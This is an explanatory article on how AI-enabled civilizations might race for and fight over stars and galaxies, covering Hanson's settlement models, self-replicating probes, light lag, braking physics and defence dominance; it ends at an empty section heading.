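# Conflict over the settlement and defence of space by AI-era civilizations

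## Why rivals might compete for the stars, and what limits them

Groups able to reach other stars might compete for the same ones, and perhaps fight over them. No spacecraft from Earth has reached another star, and astronomers have not confirmed any civilization elsewhere, but the prospect of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has made such conflict seem less remote. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers could compress a century of technical progress into a decade, and that voyages to other star systems might follow soon after the first industry in space.

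Nobody owns the matter and energy of space, known as the cosmic commons, so they are open to whoever arrives first, much as fish in the open ocean go to whoever catches them. This rewards settlers for moving fast, which uses up resources. In the worst case, which the economist Robin Hanson called "burning the cosmic commons", settlers use what they find to reach the next place before their rivals and leave little for any other purpose.

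*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, lists five motives for racing to settle space. Some groups want to settle the universe for its own sake. Others want to escape a dominant power, and the dominant power may want to stop them, perhaps by sending "police probes" ahead. A civilization may fear losing everything to one supernova or one civil war. And a civilization that would happily leave the universe alone may fear that others will not. A common objection is that advanced societies would outgrow the wish to expand. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that every subgroup with the means would have to outgrow it, since a single exception starts the process. This is a good reply to a claim about all civilizations, but it has less force against one well-governed civilization that keeps its subgroups in check. On their argument,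 though, the surest way to keep them in check may be to get everywhere first.

### Machines as settlers

Little of this literature is about crewed ships. Armstrong and Sandberg note that a vessel with human couples, life support and a factory would weigh thousands of tons and have social problems. They prefer the self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on. Nobody knows how small one could be. An engineering design from 1980 weighed 500 tons and would have taken 500 years to copy itself. Armstrong and Sandberg settle on 30 grams, nearly 17 million times lighter, partly by analogy with the acorn, which can weigh a gram and still builds a tree that makes more acorns.

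Machines can also survive the journey. If a probe's contents can lie inert for the centuries between stars, they can probably do so for the far longer crossing to another galaxy. People could follow as data. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, points out that sending bodies between galaxies would take enormous resources, while the information needed to rebuild bodies or minds would weigh almost nothing. Estimates for one brain run to hundreds of terabytes, and a gram of DNA can store hundreds of petabytes, enough for roughly a thousand brains. Nobody can yet extract this information from a brain, so the probe's own AI matters more to the argument. It would have to find ore, repair faults and deal with rivals when advice would take years to arrive.

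The speed of construction also matters. Human labour has always limited industry, because more machines need more people to run them. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI and dexterous robots would remove this limit, so that factories could build factories and output might double every few years or even months. They concede that they cannot say how fast growth would be at its peak, and in 2025 they compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of a very drunk person.

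Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how long robots would take to turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm, a great number of solar collectors that capture much of the Sun's light. The robots start by laying a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. A tenth of the power throws rock into space, and the rest goes on refining it or is lost. Half of the rock becomes lightweight collectors, which take five years to make and place in orbit and then supply more power for mining. Within days, a collector supplies as much energy as was used to produce it, so the five-year wait limits the speed of growth, and each round multiplies the power several hundredfold. Mercury is used up after 31 years, most of it in the last four. The calculation shows that energy is no obstacle, but Armstrong and Sandberg assume from the outset that machines could do every step without people.

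### The size of the prize

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Earth catches roughly one part in two billion of that, and MacAskill and Moorhouse put humanity's energy use at about 0.01 per cent of what Earth catches, so the Sun's output is some 20 trillion times present human use. On the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's scale, a star-scale (type II) civilization would use all the power of its star, and a galaxy-scale (type III) civilization all the power of its galaxy. The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars.

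Beyond the Milky Way, the accelerating expansion of the universe limits how far light leaving Earth today can ever get. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) defines the event horizon as this farthest distance. Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deed Field, a long exposure of a tiny patch of sky, are already beyond it. Olson puts the horizon at 16.6 billion light-years, measured in today's distances. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, named the region inside it the affectable universe.

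Estimates of how many galaxies and stars are within reach vary. Ord estimates about 20 billion galaxies and at least 10²¹ stars, MacAskill and Moorhouse about 10 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, and Armstrong and Sandberg about four billion galaxies for probes launched at 99 per cent of light speed. Much of the spread probably comes from what counts as a galaxy, since Armstrong and Sandberg start from a census of bright ones only. The star counts agree better. Gott, Jurić, Schlegel and colleagues calculated in *A Map of the Universe* (2005) that Earth's radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars.

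Rivals might compete for the stars for two reasons, even though 10²¹ stars shared among ten billion people comes to 100 billion each. First, self-copying industry grows by doubling, and needs only about 70 doublings to go from one star to 10²¹, while the volume within reach grows no faster than the cube of the time elapsed. Demand can therefore overtake supply at the frontier even in an almost empty universe. Second, rivals care about relative shares. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that the first country or company to take the solar system's resources could outgrow all the others without attacking anyone, and so gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one group to dominate everyone else.

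### Three physical limits

Nothing travels faster than light, so news from Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system to the Sun, is more than four years old when it arrives, and a reply takes as long again. This delay, called light lag, affects seeing, signalling and aiming. Human governments once faced similar delays. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* recalls that authority moved at the speed of the human body before mounted couriers and the telegraph, and that ancient Israelite communities relied on runners for law and warning. A commander on Earth could not direct a battle at Alpha Centauri and would learn the result only years later. Light lag also makes aiming harder, because an attacker sees where a target was years ago, and a target that makes small, unpredictable changes of course (jitter) may have gone elsewhere.

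Between galaxies the lag can become permanent silence. Olson treats the horizon distance, R_max, as a travel budget. Settlers who fly at speed v, as a fraction of light speed, to a galaxy at distance R use up R/v of the budget, because light would have covered that distance during their trip. Every message between the colony and home then uses up another R. If n messages exhaust the budget exactly, then

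R/v + nR = R_max, which gives R = v·R_max / (1 + nv).

Setting n = 0 gives the farthest galaxy the settlers can reach, and n = 1 gives the farthest from which a new colony can still send one signal home. The share of the settled volume within the one-signal distance is 1/(1 + v)³, where v is the settlers' speed as a fraction of light speed. That share is half at v = 0.26, about 30 per cent at v = 0.5, and approaches one eighth as v approaches 1. Colonies beyond that distance could never report to the galaxy that founded the civilization. The home galaxy could exchange about 2,770 messages with NGC 300, six million light-years away, and about 70 with the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away. The expansion of the universe does not limit the number of messages within the Local Group, the few galaxies that gravity binds to the Milky Way.

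The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that a superintelligence with purely local aims, such as the fate of one planet, would still harvest distant galaxies for computing power and fortifications. Olson replies that a galaxy has no value to such a mind once nothing from it can reach home. Settlement would continue past that point only if each colony found its own reasons to take the next galaxy.

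High speeds also take a lot of energy. A ship's kinetic energy is (γ − 1)mc², where m is its mass, v its speed, c the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), which grows without bound as v approaches c. A ship at 99.9 per cent of light speed is less than one per cent faster than one at 99 per cent, but has about three and a half times the kinetic energy.

Finally, a settler has to stop. Launch machinery can stay at home, but a rocket that brakes at the far end must carry its braking fuel all the way, and each kilogram of that fuel needs further fuel to slow it down. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) calculates that even a perfect rocket, which turns its fuel entirely into light, must coast with 3.7 times its arrival mass to brake from 87 per cent of light speed. Fusion and fission engines need far more fuel. A probe might instead drag a magnetic sail against the field of the target galaxy, and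 on the longest trips the expansion of the universe does some of the braking. A relativistic projectile, a weapon thrown at a large fraction of light speed, destroys by its energy of motion and so never needs to slow down.

### Who would compete, and where

Factions from Earth, whether states, companies, religious movements or AI systems, would start from the same place at about the same time. They could watch one another's preparations, and Sandberg shows that the richer side can then match its rival's launches and make its own faster. Their descendants might become rivals in turn. A speaker on the 80,000 Hours podcast expected humanity to scatter until it can no longer coordinate, and suggested first settling some things that should hold for all descendants. How far the branches would drift apart depends on the route. Short hops from star to star mean many generations of colonies, each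 of which could change. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, probes fly straight to distant galaxies, so two or three generations of machines reach nearly every star and may keep the founders' aims.

Alien civilizations would share no history with humanity, and nobody would know where or when they had started. Olson says collisions between expanding civilizations are possible, and even quite likely, depending on how much one trusts arguments that infer the number of aliens from humanity's position in cosmic history.

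The distance between the parties changes what a conflict could be like:

| Where | One-way light lag | Probable contestants | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the solar system | Minutes to hours | Factions from Earth | Sunlight, asteroids, planets |
| Between neighbouring stars | Years to decades | Factions racing outward; their descendants | Whole star systems |
| Between galaxies | Millions of years or more | Remote descendants; alien civilizations | Galaxies that will later slip out of reach |

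Inside the solar system, rivals could still threaten, bargain and back down much as states do now. Travel between stars would take so long that different people might be in charge by the time a fleet sent to answer a provocation arrived. Travel between galaxies would take long enough that a different species might be there instead.

### Holding ground and striking first

Whether a race for the stars would turn into a war depends heavily on whether territory is easier to defend or to attack. A situation is defence-dominant when holding territory requires fewer resources than seizing or destroying it, and offence-dominant when the reverse is true. MacAskill and Moorhouse give small drones as an example of offence dominance, since a swarm currently costs much less than protection against one. If attacking star systems is also easier than defending them, arriving early secures nothing. But they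 think star systems favour the defender. If so, the first to arrive keeps what it finds, and the contest is mostly over once the ships have landed, which makes an early start more tempting.

Sandberg assumes that settlers can keep whatever they claim, because a defender able to convert matter into energy could burn its resources before an invader took them. The invader would then have spent resources on the voyage and gained nothing. He acknowledges that this argument fails against an invader with other goals. A rival that wanted its neighbour gone, for example, would still have a reason to attack even if the resources were burned.

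A first strike is an attack meant to disarm a rival before it acts. A second strike is retaliation with the weapons that survive. Fear alone can lead to a first strike. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a nuclear power that develops an effective missile defence and could then attack without fear of retaliation. Other powers that see this coming may feel pressed to attack while their own missiles still work.

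### Kinds of evidence

Since nobody has watched any of this happen, all the evidence is indirect. Physical calculations can rule things out, and economic models, game theory and simulations can show what follows from stated assumptions about the players, but none of these methods can show whether real settlers would fit those assumptions. Paper war-games test only the weapons their designers thought of. Astronomers can search the sky for traces of expansion or war, but the lack of any so far has many possible explanations. The conflicts in history are real, but they all took place on one planet between members of one species, and forecasts record the judgement of people who have never seen a comparable case. Much of the physical work is what Armstrong and Sandberg call exploratory engineering, the study of machines that known physics permits but nobody can yet build. They admit that showing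 a machine is possible is much easier than estimating when, how or whether anyone could build it.

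## Economic models of a settlement race without owners

The idea that a race to settle the stars could use up the resources the settlers are competing for comes mainly from the economist Hanson (1998). His *Burning the Cosmic Commons* aimed to use formal economics in place of the hunches about alien societies that guided the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Some researchers supposed that life fills every niche it can reach. Others, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, supposed that warlike civilizations destroy themselves early, so that only peaceful ones last long enough to travel. Hanson works out which settlers would still be at the edge of the settled region after a very long time and what they must be like, rather than guessing what settlers in general would want.

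### Hanson's settlers

Hanson treats space as a desert with a few "oases", such as stars. A "seed" lands at an oasis and starts a colony, which grows on the local resources and later launches seeds of its own. A colony that stays for s years builds up resources R(s), after paying for its launch equipment. Each seed costs C, so the colony can launch R/C of them. Dust, cosmic rays and breakdowns destroy many seeds in flight, and A is the number that must set out for one to survive a journey of length x. The number of seeds that one colony can expect to deliver alive to the next region is therefore

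G = R(s) / (C × A).

The time from one landing to the next is T = s + x/v, where x is the distance between landings, v is the speed of the seeds, and s includes the time spent on the ground and the time a seed needs to stop. The settlers' average speed, x/T, is always lower than v because of s.

To keep the model tractable, Hanson assumes that all oases are alike and that every colony has the same technology, which has stopped improving. Seeds fly past many oases before they land, and a seed that finds its target occupied is too worn out to try another. The paper's title refers to its assumption that nobody enforces a claim to an empty oasis, so the first seed to land there gets it. Hanson thinks such claims would be especially hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a substantial fraction of light speed. He also ignores differences in the resources needed to defend an oasis, and his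 settlers never attack one another.

He also has to assume that the settlers' values differ or can change, that colonies are free to act on their own values, and that, if several civilizations are expanding, they start far enough apart for selection to take effect before they meet.

### Why only the fastest stay in front

At a stable edge of the settled region, settlers use whatever combination of stay, distance, speed and seed design gives the highest x/T while keeping G, the number of successful daughter colonies per colony, at 1 or more. In the normal case G is exactly 1. Almost every oasis at the edge is still empty, so a surviving seed can count on finding a place to land. If settlers there regularly had G above 1, some could launch a little earlier or fly a little farther, accept fewer survivors, and still keep up their numbers. They would pull ahead, and after enough generations the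 settlers at the edge would all be their descendants. This can continue until no settlers have surplus daughter colonies to give up for a faster advance.

In an invented example, three families leave the same star for stars 20 light-years away. They fly at half the speed of light and lose nine seeds in ten for every ten light-years they cross. A colony's output doubles every 7.5 years until year 50, when the best ore runs out, and every 15 years after that. The Sprinters leave at year 50 with 100 seeds, and the Savers leave at year 100 with 1,000. The Spenders use half of their output to live well, so they need about 15 years more than the Sprinters to launch the same 100 seeds.

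| Family | Years at each star | Seeds launched | Survivors | Average speed (fraction of light speed) | Distance after 1,260 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinters | 50 | 100 | 1 | 0.22 | 280 light-years |
| Spenders | 65 | 100 | 1 | 0.19 | 240 light-years |
| Savers | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.14 | 180 light-years |

The Savers have by far the most descendants, but none of them is within 100 light-years of the front. Suppose some Savers notice that nine more of their seeds survive than they need, and aim their 1,000 seeds at stars 30 light-years away. One seed arrives, and their average speed rises from 0.14 to 0.19 of light speed. They pull ahead of the other Savers but remain slower than the Sprinters. Nobody in the example has to want to win. The Sprinters may simply be restless, in which case only restless people would be at the frontier after 1,260 years.

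### How long they stay and what they leave

Hanson also derives the moment at which a colony at the front should launch. Let w be the speed of the front, m the rate at which seeds die per light-year, and g the colony's growth rate at launch. Then

1/w = 1/v + m/g.

The left side is the time the front takes to advance one light-year. It is the sum of the flight time (1/v) and the time the colony needs to grow enough extra seeds to replace those that will die over that light-year (m/g). With the Sprinters' numbers, g is about 9 per cent a year, so they should leave once growth drops below that, which happens at year 50 in the example.

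Hanson finds that when seeds die at a constant rate per light-year, settlers at the front wait to launch until local growth has begun to slow, because until then another year at home is worth more than another year's head start. He cautiously extends this to the first departure from the solar system. Settlers who wanted their descendants to stay at the front would not leave in earnest until growth at home had started to slow, and so far the long-run trend in economic growth has been upward. This is at odds with the idea of a scramble to launch first, but Hanson's settlers have no rivals at home who might ground their ships or take their launch sites, and a faction on Earth would have to worry about both.

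With G equal to 1, only one of the seeds that a front-line colony launches succeeds, whether it launches a hundred or a trillion. If a plain seed has a one-in-a-trillion chance of arriving, a tougher seed that penetrates twice as far through the same dust has a one-in-a-million chance, so the colony should be willing to spend up to a million times as many resources on it.

Bad luck gradually pushes most settlers behind the front, where other colonies already hold many of the oases. Hanson finds that each generation there waits longer than the last before launching, falls farther behind, and is more numerous. As crowding gets worse, settlers put more effort into finding out which oases are still free, and they try poorer kinds of oasis. But they ignore resources that grow too slowly to help them catch up, and they stop coming when the chance of finding a free oasis gets too small. If an oasis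 could produce at most a million of the cheapest seeds, they would stop when that chance fell to about one in a million, and a few oases would stay empty permanently.

The settlers therefore leave resources behind. Hanson compares the settlers to a wildfire that takes the kindling and leaves most of the big trunks standing. Anything that supports fast growth has gone, and abandoned mines and launchers may remain, but most starlight and most of the mass of stars may be untouched because using them takes too long to be worthwhile. Hanson suggests this as one way settlers could have passed through our part of the galaxy without leaving obvious signs. On this account, the race does much of its damage by selecting settlers who will not stay to use what they find, and the rest by using up the best material. More patient people might later use what remains. Hanson acknowledges that slower waves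 could follow and calls his neglect of them perhaps the most serious gap in the paper. He notes only that a second wave from the same origin, moving at less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, would have covered less than half the volume the first had.

### The hardscrapple frontier

Ten years later, Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* retold the argument for general readers as a forecast of how some human descendants might live in a million years. Life at the front is "hardscrapple", meaning hard and without luxuries, because a colony that spends on comfort falls behind one that does not. The settlers can build anything that physics allows, yet they live about as close to the margin of survival as wild animals. They strip their oases with no regard for what happens after their seeds leave. Cooperation can survive under this pressure. Hanson suggests that related colonies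 might form "threads" that keep outsiders out and avoid sending two seeds to the same star, and that the better-organized threads would gain ground on the rest.

The chapter covers conflict in more detail than the paper. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need to take it, since the invader has to use resources on the voyage. He adds that long-range weapons might be able to destroy an oasis with little effort, but that the attacker would not gain its resources.

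When defence takes few resources, colonists who fall behind the front can hold the places where they stop. Settlers can compete at the front for a long time even if they occasionally divert a tiny fraction of their resources at oases far behind it. If some of those who fall behind give up the chase and develop the place where they are, later arrivals cannot dislodge them, and they can send out seeds to fill the empty oases nearby. The region behind the front then becomes lively and full, where the wildfire would have left it almost dead. Who lives there depends on which front-line settlers happened to leave people behind, and Hanson regards their habits as more or less arbitrary because the race selects only weakly against staying put. The frontier's values rule almost everywhere in the 1998 paper, but in the 2008 chapter they rule at the frontier while the much larger settled interior could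 turn out almost any way.

Hanson also describes a period in which people could still prevent the race. While the region around Earth is growing fast, anyone who leaves without permission can expect a later, richer and better-equipped expedition to catch and punish them. This becomes harder as growth at the centre slows, and once enough settlers with different temperaments are far enough away and moving fast enough, no threat or reward from the centre can reach them. He thinks the outcome depends on how strongly people coordinate during that period. As an extreme example, he imagines a strong central government that holds nearly all colonists to one standard personality for a million years. That personality might then set the pace of settlement.

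He gives at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5 per cent of humanity's descendants. He says the method works only if there are enough generations, and if personalities vary enough to begin with and are stable enough from one generation to the next. The mathematics does not determine any of these three quantities. As Hanson said in 1998, a formal model is useful because readers can see which assumptions lead to which conclusions, and so know what to look for when they doubt one of them.

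*Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* (Starling and Forgan, 2013), a simulation study from outside economics, applies an idea from the biology of parasites. A parasite that harms its host badly does well only if it can easily reach new hosts. The study simulated artificial versions of the Milky Way and gave each civilization a virulence score, from −1 for one that lives in balance with its planet to +1 for one that strips it. Civilizations with high scores were more likely to destroy themselves before they could settle anything. When civilizations could settle only the planets around their own star, the most careful outnumbered the most destructive by about five to one. When ships could also travel between stars, and their top speed was high enough, the destructive civilizations came to dominate.

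This agrees with Hanson, but much of the agreement is built into the simulation. Only civilizations with positive virulence could send ships to other stars, and more virulent ones had faster ships, so careful civilizations never had a chance to race. Colonies also did not found further colonies, whereas Hanson's argument depends on many rounds of settlement. The simulation is more useful for showing a risk that Hanson leaves out, which is that settlers who strip their home planet to leave quickly may wreck their civilization before launching anything.

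### Racing first and enjoying it later

If Hanson is right about the frontier, people who want to fill the stars with good lives seem bound to lose to people who want only to spread. An influential reply is that those who want good lives could race as hard as anyone and pursue that goal afterwards. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces this reply to Carl Shulman in 2012.

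In the reply, two neighbouring civilizations begin to spread at about the same time. The Eudaimonians (from the Greek word for flourishing) want worlds full of people with rich and happy lives. The Locusts care only about expanding as fast as possible. Eudaimonians who stopped at each star to enjoy it would fall steadily behind, like the Spenders. But they can send probes that behave just like Locust probes until the farthest reachable galaxies are settled, and only then switch to building good lives.

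The only extra thing Eudaimonian probes have to carry is the instruction to switch. Any self-replicating probe needs an AI, star maps and a huge library of designs, so the instruction might add a billionth to its stored data, and the data make up only part of the probe's mass. If this slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years. Stray dust and the uneven spacing of stars would cause larger differences. In the earlier example, a family that diverted a billionth of its output instead of half would lose less than a second at each star.

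Even this handicap would eventually decide the race over an unlimited distance, because the faster side would surround the slower one, but the accelerating expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can go and so how long selection has to work. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) compares settlers who spread at 50 per cent of light speed and need 10 million years to fill the space they reach with settlers who spread at 52 per cent but need 100 million years. The slower-moving settlers fill more of the universe at first, and the faster ones overtake them late. If the expansion of space is ignored and each delay counts once, as a late start, the two fronts draw level after about 2.3 billion years. Since a lead of two percentage points takes that long to make up for the longer delay, a handicap of one part in a trillion can hardly matter.

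The argument also holds that burning a star system to reach the next one slightly sooner makes sense only while there are many more systems to win. As these run out, the Eudaimonians can stop burning well before the Locusts do, and keep what they save. The two sides would end up with roughly equal shares of the reachable universe. That is still only half of what the Eudaimonians could have had without the Locusts, so even on this view it matters whether Locusts exist.

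This is a strong answer to the worry that good aims would be a heavy burden for settlers. It addresses less fully how much Eudaimonians would have to use up to match the Locusts' pace. If each hop used up most of a star system, Eudaimonians who kept pace would have consumed most of their own territory by the time they were ready to enjoy it, and only the last systems they reached would be intact. The size of this loss depends on how much of each star the fastest settlers would need. If Hanson is right that they would take only the small part that is easiest to use and leave the rest, patient settlers could return to most of their stars and find plenty to use.

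The plan also requires settlers to put off acting on their concerns, which is not always possible. *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering* concedes that humane settlers could postpone some tasks, such as working out how to create happy minds without causing suffering. But they would have to prevent some kinds of large-scale suffering from the start, and the expansion itself might cause some of it. If the fastest probes had minds that could suffer, for instance, settlers who cared would have to slow down and redesign them while indifferent settlers kept going. The size of this handicap is unknown, but it could be far larger than one part in a trillion.

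### Shelter behind a strong defence

Assadi asks more broadly about what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition leads to a world that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but the same land fed many more of them, so they tended to win fights over it. Over thousands of years most hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, although nobody had decided on a world of farmers. Assadi thinks settlers in an uncoordinated expansion through space might change in a similar way, until most of them cared mainly about copying themselves.

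Assadi names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong agreements among many independent powers, or a strong defensive advantage. He finds it hard to see what else could, so the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three fail. If each has an even chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed, the probability is at least one in eight. He uses these odds only as an illustration, to argue that someone must be very confident in at least one of the three to dismiss the danger.

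Defence matters because a community that nobody can conquer can survive even if it is inefficient. Assadi's example is hunter-gatherers on remote islands, such as the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, who escaped competition from farmers as long as farmers had no ships that could reach them. The sea protected them better than any army could have, and without any effort on their part, but only while shipbuilding was poor. Assadi therefore requires a defensive advantage to be stable as well as strong. Space might provide one in the very long run, because after tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will have separated groups of galaxies so completely that nothing can pass between them.

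Even a perfect defence would not stop the race for empty stars, though it would let the race end, after which the winners could relax. Assadi accepts that this works only if people are willing to give up present consumption for benefits in the far future, and he does not know whether they would be.

Maxipok is the principle that avoiding existential catastrophe should take priority over every other way of improving the long-term future. It makes most sense if the future will be either nearly ideal or nearly worthless. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that where defence dominates, groups with different values could divide the resources of space among themselves, and the value of the future could then fall between these extremes, depending on who got how much. If so, the outcome of the race matters even to people who are sure that humanity will survive it.

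### Rivals with nothing to bargain over

Racing first and relaxing later is a case of a more general idea that AI safety researchers call the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that a group with good aims can copy whatever its rivals do to gain resources, so its aims put it at no disadvantage. For example, a civilization that wants happy people and a rival that wants only paperclips, a stock example of a pointless goal, have the same best strategy until the end, when they use their winnings differently. Both also lose when they burn stars to get ahead, because burned stars yield neither happy people nor paperclips. Both would gain from an agreement to slow down, but it is hard to make one that each side can trust across light-years.

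A Locust civilization, by contrast, loses nothing it cares about when it burns a whole galaxy to speed up its next hop by one per cent, so it has no reason to agree to stop. Copying the Locusts would not help either, because the copier would destroy things that it values and they do not. Better treaties and verification would help against the paperclip civilization but not against the Locusts. If star systems turn out to be hard to defend, treaties and verification would not prevent an arms race with the Locusts either, because Locusts would not regret what they spent on weapons.

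Other differences could favour the less scrupulous side. A civilization may refuse to lie or break its promises, have fragile biological people to protect, or spend time making sure that its distant colonies keep its values, while a rival does not care what its colonies become. Stopping to think before it launches also delays its start. Each of these disadvantages may be small, but a large probe does not make them negligible, as it does the burden of carrying a line of stored instructions.

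The most direct remedy would be to prevent anyone from creating Locusts, or to stop them while they are weak. That calls for very close control over what kinds of minds people may build and who may leave the solar system. Such control could turn into tyranny or freeze a civilization in its early mistakes, so it might do as much harm as it prevented. It would also have to come early, because in Hanson's account of the frontier, the centre loses its power over the settlers once its own growth has slowed and they are far enough away.

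### Short hops, faithful copies and respected claims

Much of the disagreement depends on how many stops the settlers make. Hanson (2008) assumes that no seed can reliably cross a million light-years in one voyage, so the quickest way to go far is to stop often. Settlers who move 20 light-years at a time, as the Sprinters do, need 5,000 generations to cross the Milky Way's roughly 100,000 light-years, which gives selection plenty of time to act on small differences in speed. Armstrong and Sandberg's direct flights to other galaxies take only two or three generations, so selection can do little beyond favouring whoever launched first, launched most or chose the best design at the start. If probes can make such flights, Hanson's frontier never has time to form.

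Settlers' values also have to differ, or to change along the way. Living things mutate because copying their genes introduces errors, but a digital probe can compare several copies of its instructions and correct any that have changed. Assadi thinks that advanced AI systems might preserve complicated values indefinitely in this way, and that people could restore a system to an earlier state if its values drifted. This would remove most accidental change, but a colony could still decide to rewrite its own aims. Restoring a system also requires somebody close enough to notice the drift and strong enough to correct it, which light lag makes unlikely at the frontier.

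Perfect copying would not help if some of the first settlers were already Locusts, because it would preserve them along with everyone else. Hanson's argument requires only variety at the start or change on the way, and he says that with enough generations, one or two personalities determined to win at any cost would be enough. The best protection against a Hanson frontier would therefore be faithful copying combined with a carefully chosen first generation, but that choice would be difficult in a race from Earth between many factions.

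The models also depend on what rivals do about claims. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star and that settlers need few resources to hold a star once they have landed. If rivals respected claims staked in advance, settlers would gain nothing by arriving early and would have much less reason to use resources for speed. If settlers could not hold even the stars they occupied, the Eudaimonians could never safely stop racing, because those who kept racing could take everything from them. Their plan works only if an empty star goes to the first to arrive and an occupied star stays with its owner. In 1998 Hanson set aside differences in the resources needed for defence, and in 2008 he assumed that defending against invasion took few resources because voyages between stars take many. He did not calculate the resources needed to defend a star system in either work, and Assadi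 leaves open whether technology will eventually favour attackers or defenders.

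## How fast settlers could travel and what speed would cost

Hanson never estimated what fraction of a galaxy his racing settlers would use up, and his papers are compatible with either less than a millionth or nearly all of it. The fraction depends on how much energy a probe needs to go a little faster and how much sooner the extra speed gets it to its destination.

### Six hours of sunlight

*Eternity in six hours* takes its title from the time the Sun would need to power a probe launch to every galaxy within reach. For the launcher, Armstrong and Sandberg suggest a coilgun, a long row of electromagnets that switch on in turn and pull the probe along, and they assume that half of the energy supplied ends up in the probe's motion. A Dyson swarm provides the power by turning a third of the Sun's light into useful work. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, the part that builds copies,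 plus whatever it needs to stop at the far end. The choice of brake sets the launch speed and the launch mass:

| Brake | Launch speed (fraction of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to power every launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 0.5 | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 0.8 | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
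| Antimatter rocket | 0.99 | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |
| None (cosmic expansion slows the probe) | 0.99 | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes |

The totals are small because the home star has to power only the first probes into each galaxy. On arrival, a replicator takes apart a local planet, builds its own swarm and uses local starlight to reach the other stars. The first probes are also light. All 165 billion antimatter probes together would weigh about 800 million tonnes, compared with 3.3 × 10²⁰ tonnes for Mercury. Six hours is roughly one seven-trillionth of the time the Sun has left to shine.

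Launch time is proportional to the replicator's mass. With the 500-tonne design from 1980, the same launches would take the swarm's whole output for between 750 and 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg rightly call this insignificant on a cosmic scale, but a faction in a race could hardly keep the whole swarm to itself for that long. Armstrong and Sandberg also leave out the size of the launcher. To accelerate a probe to 99 per cent of light speed at 100,000 times Earth's gravity, a coilgun would have to be almost four times as long as the distance from Earth to the Sun. Lasers or particle beams, which they mention as alternatives, could push a probe without a barrel.

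Moving people takes far more energy than sending probes. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) assumes a thousand tonnes of ship for each of ten billion people, and estimates that reaching a tenth of light speed and stopping again would take about 10³¹ joules. That is seven times the kinetic energy of all the fusion probes in the table, and it would move one civilization to one destination. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) considers much smaller probes, of 10 kilograms each, travelling at one per cent of light speed. Each has 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, about half a day's output from a large power station. Launching one a year for 10,000 years would send a probe to every star system within 100 light-years.

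*Against the Empire* (2008) argues that interstellar expansion will probably always take a lot of resources unless physics allows shortcuts such as wormholes. This is right relative to the resources humanity has now, since one fusion probe travelling at 80 per cent of light speed has more kinetic energy than humanity uses in a year. But that energy is a tiny fraction of a star's output, so the disagreement is mostly about whether anyone will ever control the output of a star.

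### Stopping at the far end

The masses in the table come from the relativistic rocket equation. If u is the speed at which a rocket throws out its exhaust, the ratio of its mass before braking to its mass after braking is

m₀/m₁ = exp[(c/u) × artanh(v/c)].

Because u is in the exponent, a slower exhaust greatly increases the starting mass a rocket needs. Armstrong and Sandberg use exhaust speeds of 57 per cent of light speed for antimatter, 8.4 per cent for fusion and 4 per cent for fission. To stop 30 grams from half of light speed, an antimatter rocket needs a starting mass of 79 grams, a fusion rocket 20 kilograms and a fission rocket 31 tonnes. From 99 per cent of light speed, the antimatter rocket needs 3.2 kilograms, the fusion rocket 1.3 billion tonnes and the fission rocket one and a half times the mass of Jupiter.

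Small changes in the engine therefore greatly change the mass needed to stop. Sandberg later assumed a fusion exhaust at 11.9 per cent of light speed, which cuts that mass from about 14 tonnes to about 300 kilograms when stopping from 80 per cent of light speed. Armstrong and Sandberg name engine efficiency as one of the two weakest points in their design.

A probe could avoid the problem by braking without fuel, but each method has a drawback. Braking with a magnetic sail or by passing close to stars would be easier for a light probe and harder for a fast one, and nobody has tested either method at these speeds. Cosmic expansion slows a probe very gradually, since distances in the far future will take about 12 billion years to double, and a probe aimed to arrive with no speed left would take infinitely long to get there. A settler with a rival would not rely on expansion to reach any galaxy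 the rival could reach sooner.

Slower travel makes braking easy. *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"* (2022) proposes using black holes' gravity to accelerate robotic craft towards the Andromeda galaxy at about a tenth of light speed, with technology that exists or known physics allows. To stop from that speed, a fusion rocket needs to begin braking with little more than three times its final mass. The journey would take about 25 million years, so any rival with a coilgun could leave 20 million years later and still arrive first.

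### Dust and heat

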